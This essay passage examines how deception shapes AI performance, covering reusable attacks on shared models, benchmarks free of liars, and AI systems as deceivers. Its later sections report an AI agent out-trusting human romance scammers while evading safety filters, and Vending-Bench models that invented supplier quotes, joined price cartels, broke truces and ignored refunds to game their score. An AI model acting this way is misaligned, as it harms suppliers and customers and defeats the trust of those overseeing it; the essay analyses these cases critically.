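Suppose a false story has a one-in-five chance of fooling any given decision-maker, and 100 shops each employ a clerk who judges independently. A liar who takes one story to all 100 will succeed about 20 times. Now suppose all the shops use the same AI model, which always gives the same answer to the same story. Each story then works either everywhere or nowhere. The average is still 20 successes per story, but the liar can test stories on one shop first. It takes five attempts on average to find one that works, and the liar can then use it at the other 99.

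Real clerks aren't fully independent, since a convincing sob story will move many of them, and real models vary their answers somewhat, but the difference is still large enough to matter. A Go expert exploited the same weakness in KataGo, practising one trick against it and then winning repeatedly.

The problem is worse when a liar can easily try again. If a lie has a 1% chance of working each time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A clerk who received 300 versions of the same complaint would notice long before the last one. A program can detect the repetition only if its owner has it keep count. A shop that blocked customers after three refusals would cut the liar's chance to 3%, unless the liar could open new accounts.

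Shared flaws also weaken insurance, one of the main substitutes for detecting lies. Imagine 1,000 shops that each have a 1% chance per year of losing £10,000 to a trick. If the losses are unrelated, about ten shops claim each year and hardly ever more than 20, so an insurer with £200,000 is fairly safe. If all the shops use one model with the same flaw, there may be no claims for 99 years and then 1,000 in one week, totalling £10 million. The average loss per year is the same in both cases, but the second bankrupts the insurer.

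Some of the same features help the AI. A developer can correct every copy of a model at once, while 100 clerks each have to hear about a new trick and remember it. But the correction may cover only the reported version of the trick, as happened with KataGo's rings.

Memory and scale are probably AI's largest advantages. If a fraudster sends one photograph of a smashed mug to 40 shops, each clerk sees it once and has no reason to suspect fraud. A system that handles claims for all 40 could recognise the picture the second time. It could also follow up every claim equally thoroughly, at any hour. But the fraudster can generate a new picture for each shop, and customers may not want 40 shops to pool their records.

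How much deceivers limit AI therefore depends on whether they can reuse what they learn from repeated attempts. If anyone can open a free account and the AI judges each message alone, liars can practise on it for as long as they like. If accounts are hard to replace and the AI can compare each claim with earlier ones, repeated attempts leave a record that the AI can search better than a clerk could.

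That makes it hard to defend the premise that the gap will last. The gap would have to persist in systems that companies have redesigned to resist these attacks, but the evidence of persistent weakness comes mainly from systems that attackers could practise against freely. AI has also improved at running simulated businesses, with the average balance in Vending-Bench 2 rising from $7,524 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, but a balance alone doesn't show how well an agent handles dishonest suppliers.

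### Tests in which nobody lies

Much of the evidence that AI outperforms people comes from tasks where no one is trying to deceive it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Computer programs checked line by line several of the proofs that AI produced in 2026. These results are correct whether or not anyone involved was honest, which is a large part of why mathematics suits AI so well.

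GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that players must solve by experimenting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, on average, though its score fell to 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The puzzles are *deterministic*: the same move in the same position always has the same result, so a player can trust what it learns from an experiment. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that such closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

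Medicine looks more like an open setting, because patients sometimes lie about how much they drink or whether they took their tablets. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that started with a patient's initial complaint, then chose questions and tests until it reached a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for general physicians, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. In 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

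No patient took part in the test, so none could lie to either side. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that a second AI agent answered the questions by looking up details in existing records. Some patients may have lied when those records were made, but a doctor had the chance to question them before the test.

The human score also depends on the conditions. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test in which the system was right up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as a group of experienced physicians. Those physicians were therefore right about 21% of the time or less. The physicians in the *Science* study could consult reference materials and scored 36%.

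How much lying would it take to reverse the result? Suppose a share *s* of emergency patients lie about something important. Make the harshest possible assumption for the AI, that it gets every one of those cases wrong while the physicians do as well as before. The two are level when

80.3 × (1 − *s*) = 46.8

which gives *s* = 0.42. More than four in ten patients would have to mislead the AI before it lost its lead, and for the journal cases the figure is 57%. Since lies would also mislead some physicians, the real thresholds are probably higher.

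Here the AI's advantage on honest input could outweigh even complete gullibility. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad and the share of liars as fixed. If an AI prescribed strong painkillers to anyone who described the right symptoms, people who wanted the drugs would soon learn to describe them. A few hundred such prescriptions could do more harm than many missed diagnoses while barely changing the accuracy figure.

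Researchers could measure this directly in benchmarks by instructing some of the simulated patients to hide a fact or invent a symptom, without telling the AI or the physicians which ones, and reporting the results separately for honest and dishonest patients. They would also need to let the dishonest patients try again after a failed deception, since a single attempt would measure average performance and miss the worst case.

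### When the AI is the deceiver

The argument assumes that people always deceive the AI, never the reverse. If open settings reward deception, an AI can also benefit by deceiving people.

Language models have been able to deceive for some time. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in simple scenarios where an older GPT-3 model failed. It also cites a study in which an AI system built on GPT-4 played Werewolf in mixed groups of people and AI agents. As a werewolf, the system won as many games as the people did.

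#### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could replace the people who run romance-baiting scams. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into the work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust by text message. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

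For the experiment, 22 participants spent a week texting with two strangers. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. Accounting Today reports that the agent had separate parts for holding a conversation, timing its messages like a person, restarting a stalled chat and remembering what the participant had told it. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o, both much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

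Participants trusted the AI more than the human operator. If there were no real difference in trust, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When the AI asked participants to install an app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human asked.

In a group of 22, those percentages are about ten people and four, so a larger trial could find a much smaller gap. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) also reports that participants sent roughly 80% of their messages to the AI. It may have won their trust by talking to them more, not by being more convincing in any one message. That distinction hardly matters to a criminal, because an AI can keep up hundreds of conversations without getting tired. The study did not test whether participants would hand over their savings, which is a much bigger step than installing an app.

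The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three automatic safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which flagged none of them. The filters are designed to detect threats, abuse and similar content, but a scammer who spends weeks asking about someone's day sends only pleasant messages.

#### A record profit and eleven broken truces

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in solo runs of Vending-Bench 2, with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location and can trade or make agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals in the Arena, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for the Chinese model Kimi.

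It also invented quotes to get better prices from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it proposed or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games. It once recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later made similar proposals anyway. It also ignored customers who were owed refunds, paying out a total of $8.54 over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

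The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or had reasoned its way to a made-up one. This is close to the definition used for people because it separates lies from mistakes.

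By the test's own measure, this is a step towards outperforming people. Each agent is told that its score depends solely on its bank balance at the end of the year, and complaints to management receive only an automatic reply. But an agent that maximises its balance by ignoring refund requests is gaming the measure and defeating its purpose, which was to test whether the model could run a business that somebody would want to own. A real owner would have to deal with the angry customers, the suppliers and possibly the competition authorities.

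The dishonesty may not have earned much. If both refund totals cover six games, matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost Claude Opus 5 about $108 per game. That is about 1% of the average balances in the Arena games that Andon Labs ran in September, which were between $7,930 and $10,530.

GPT-6 Astra then beat the record by more than $4,000 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. High scores therefore don't require deception, although nobody has run the same model with and without lying to measure how much lying affects the score. Good conduct doesn't reliably carry over to related models. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for.

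An agent that uses an invented quote to buy soda for less gains at the supplier's expense, while one that finds a better delivery route raises its profit without taking anything from anyone. Both gains look the same in a bank balance. If enough agents invent quotes, suppliers will stop believing even true ones, and honest buyers will have to show an invoice to get a discount they could once get with a truthful email.
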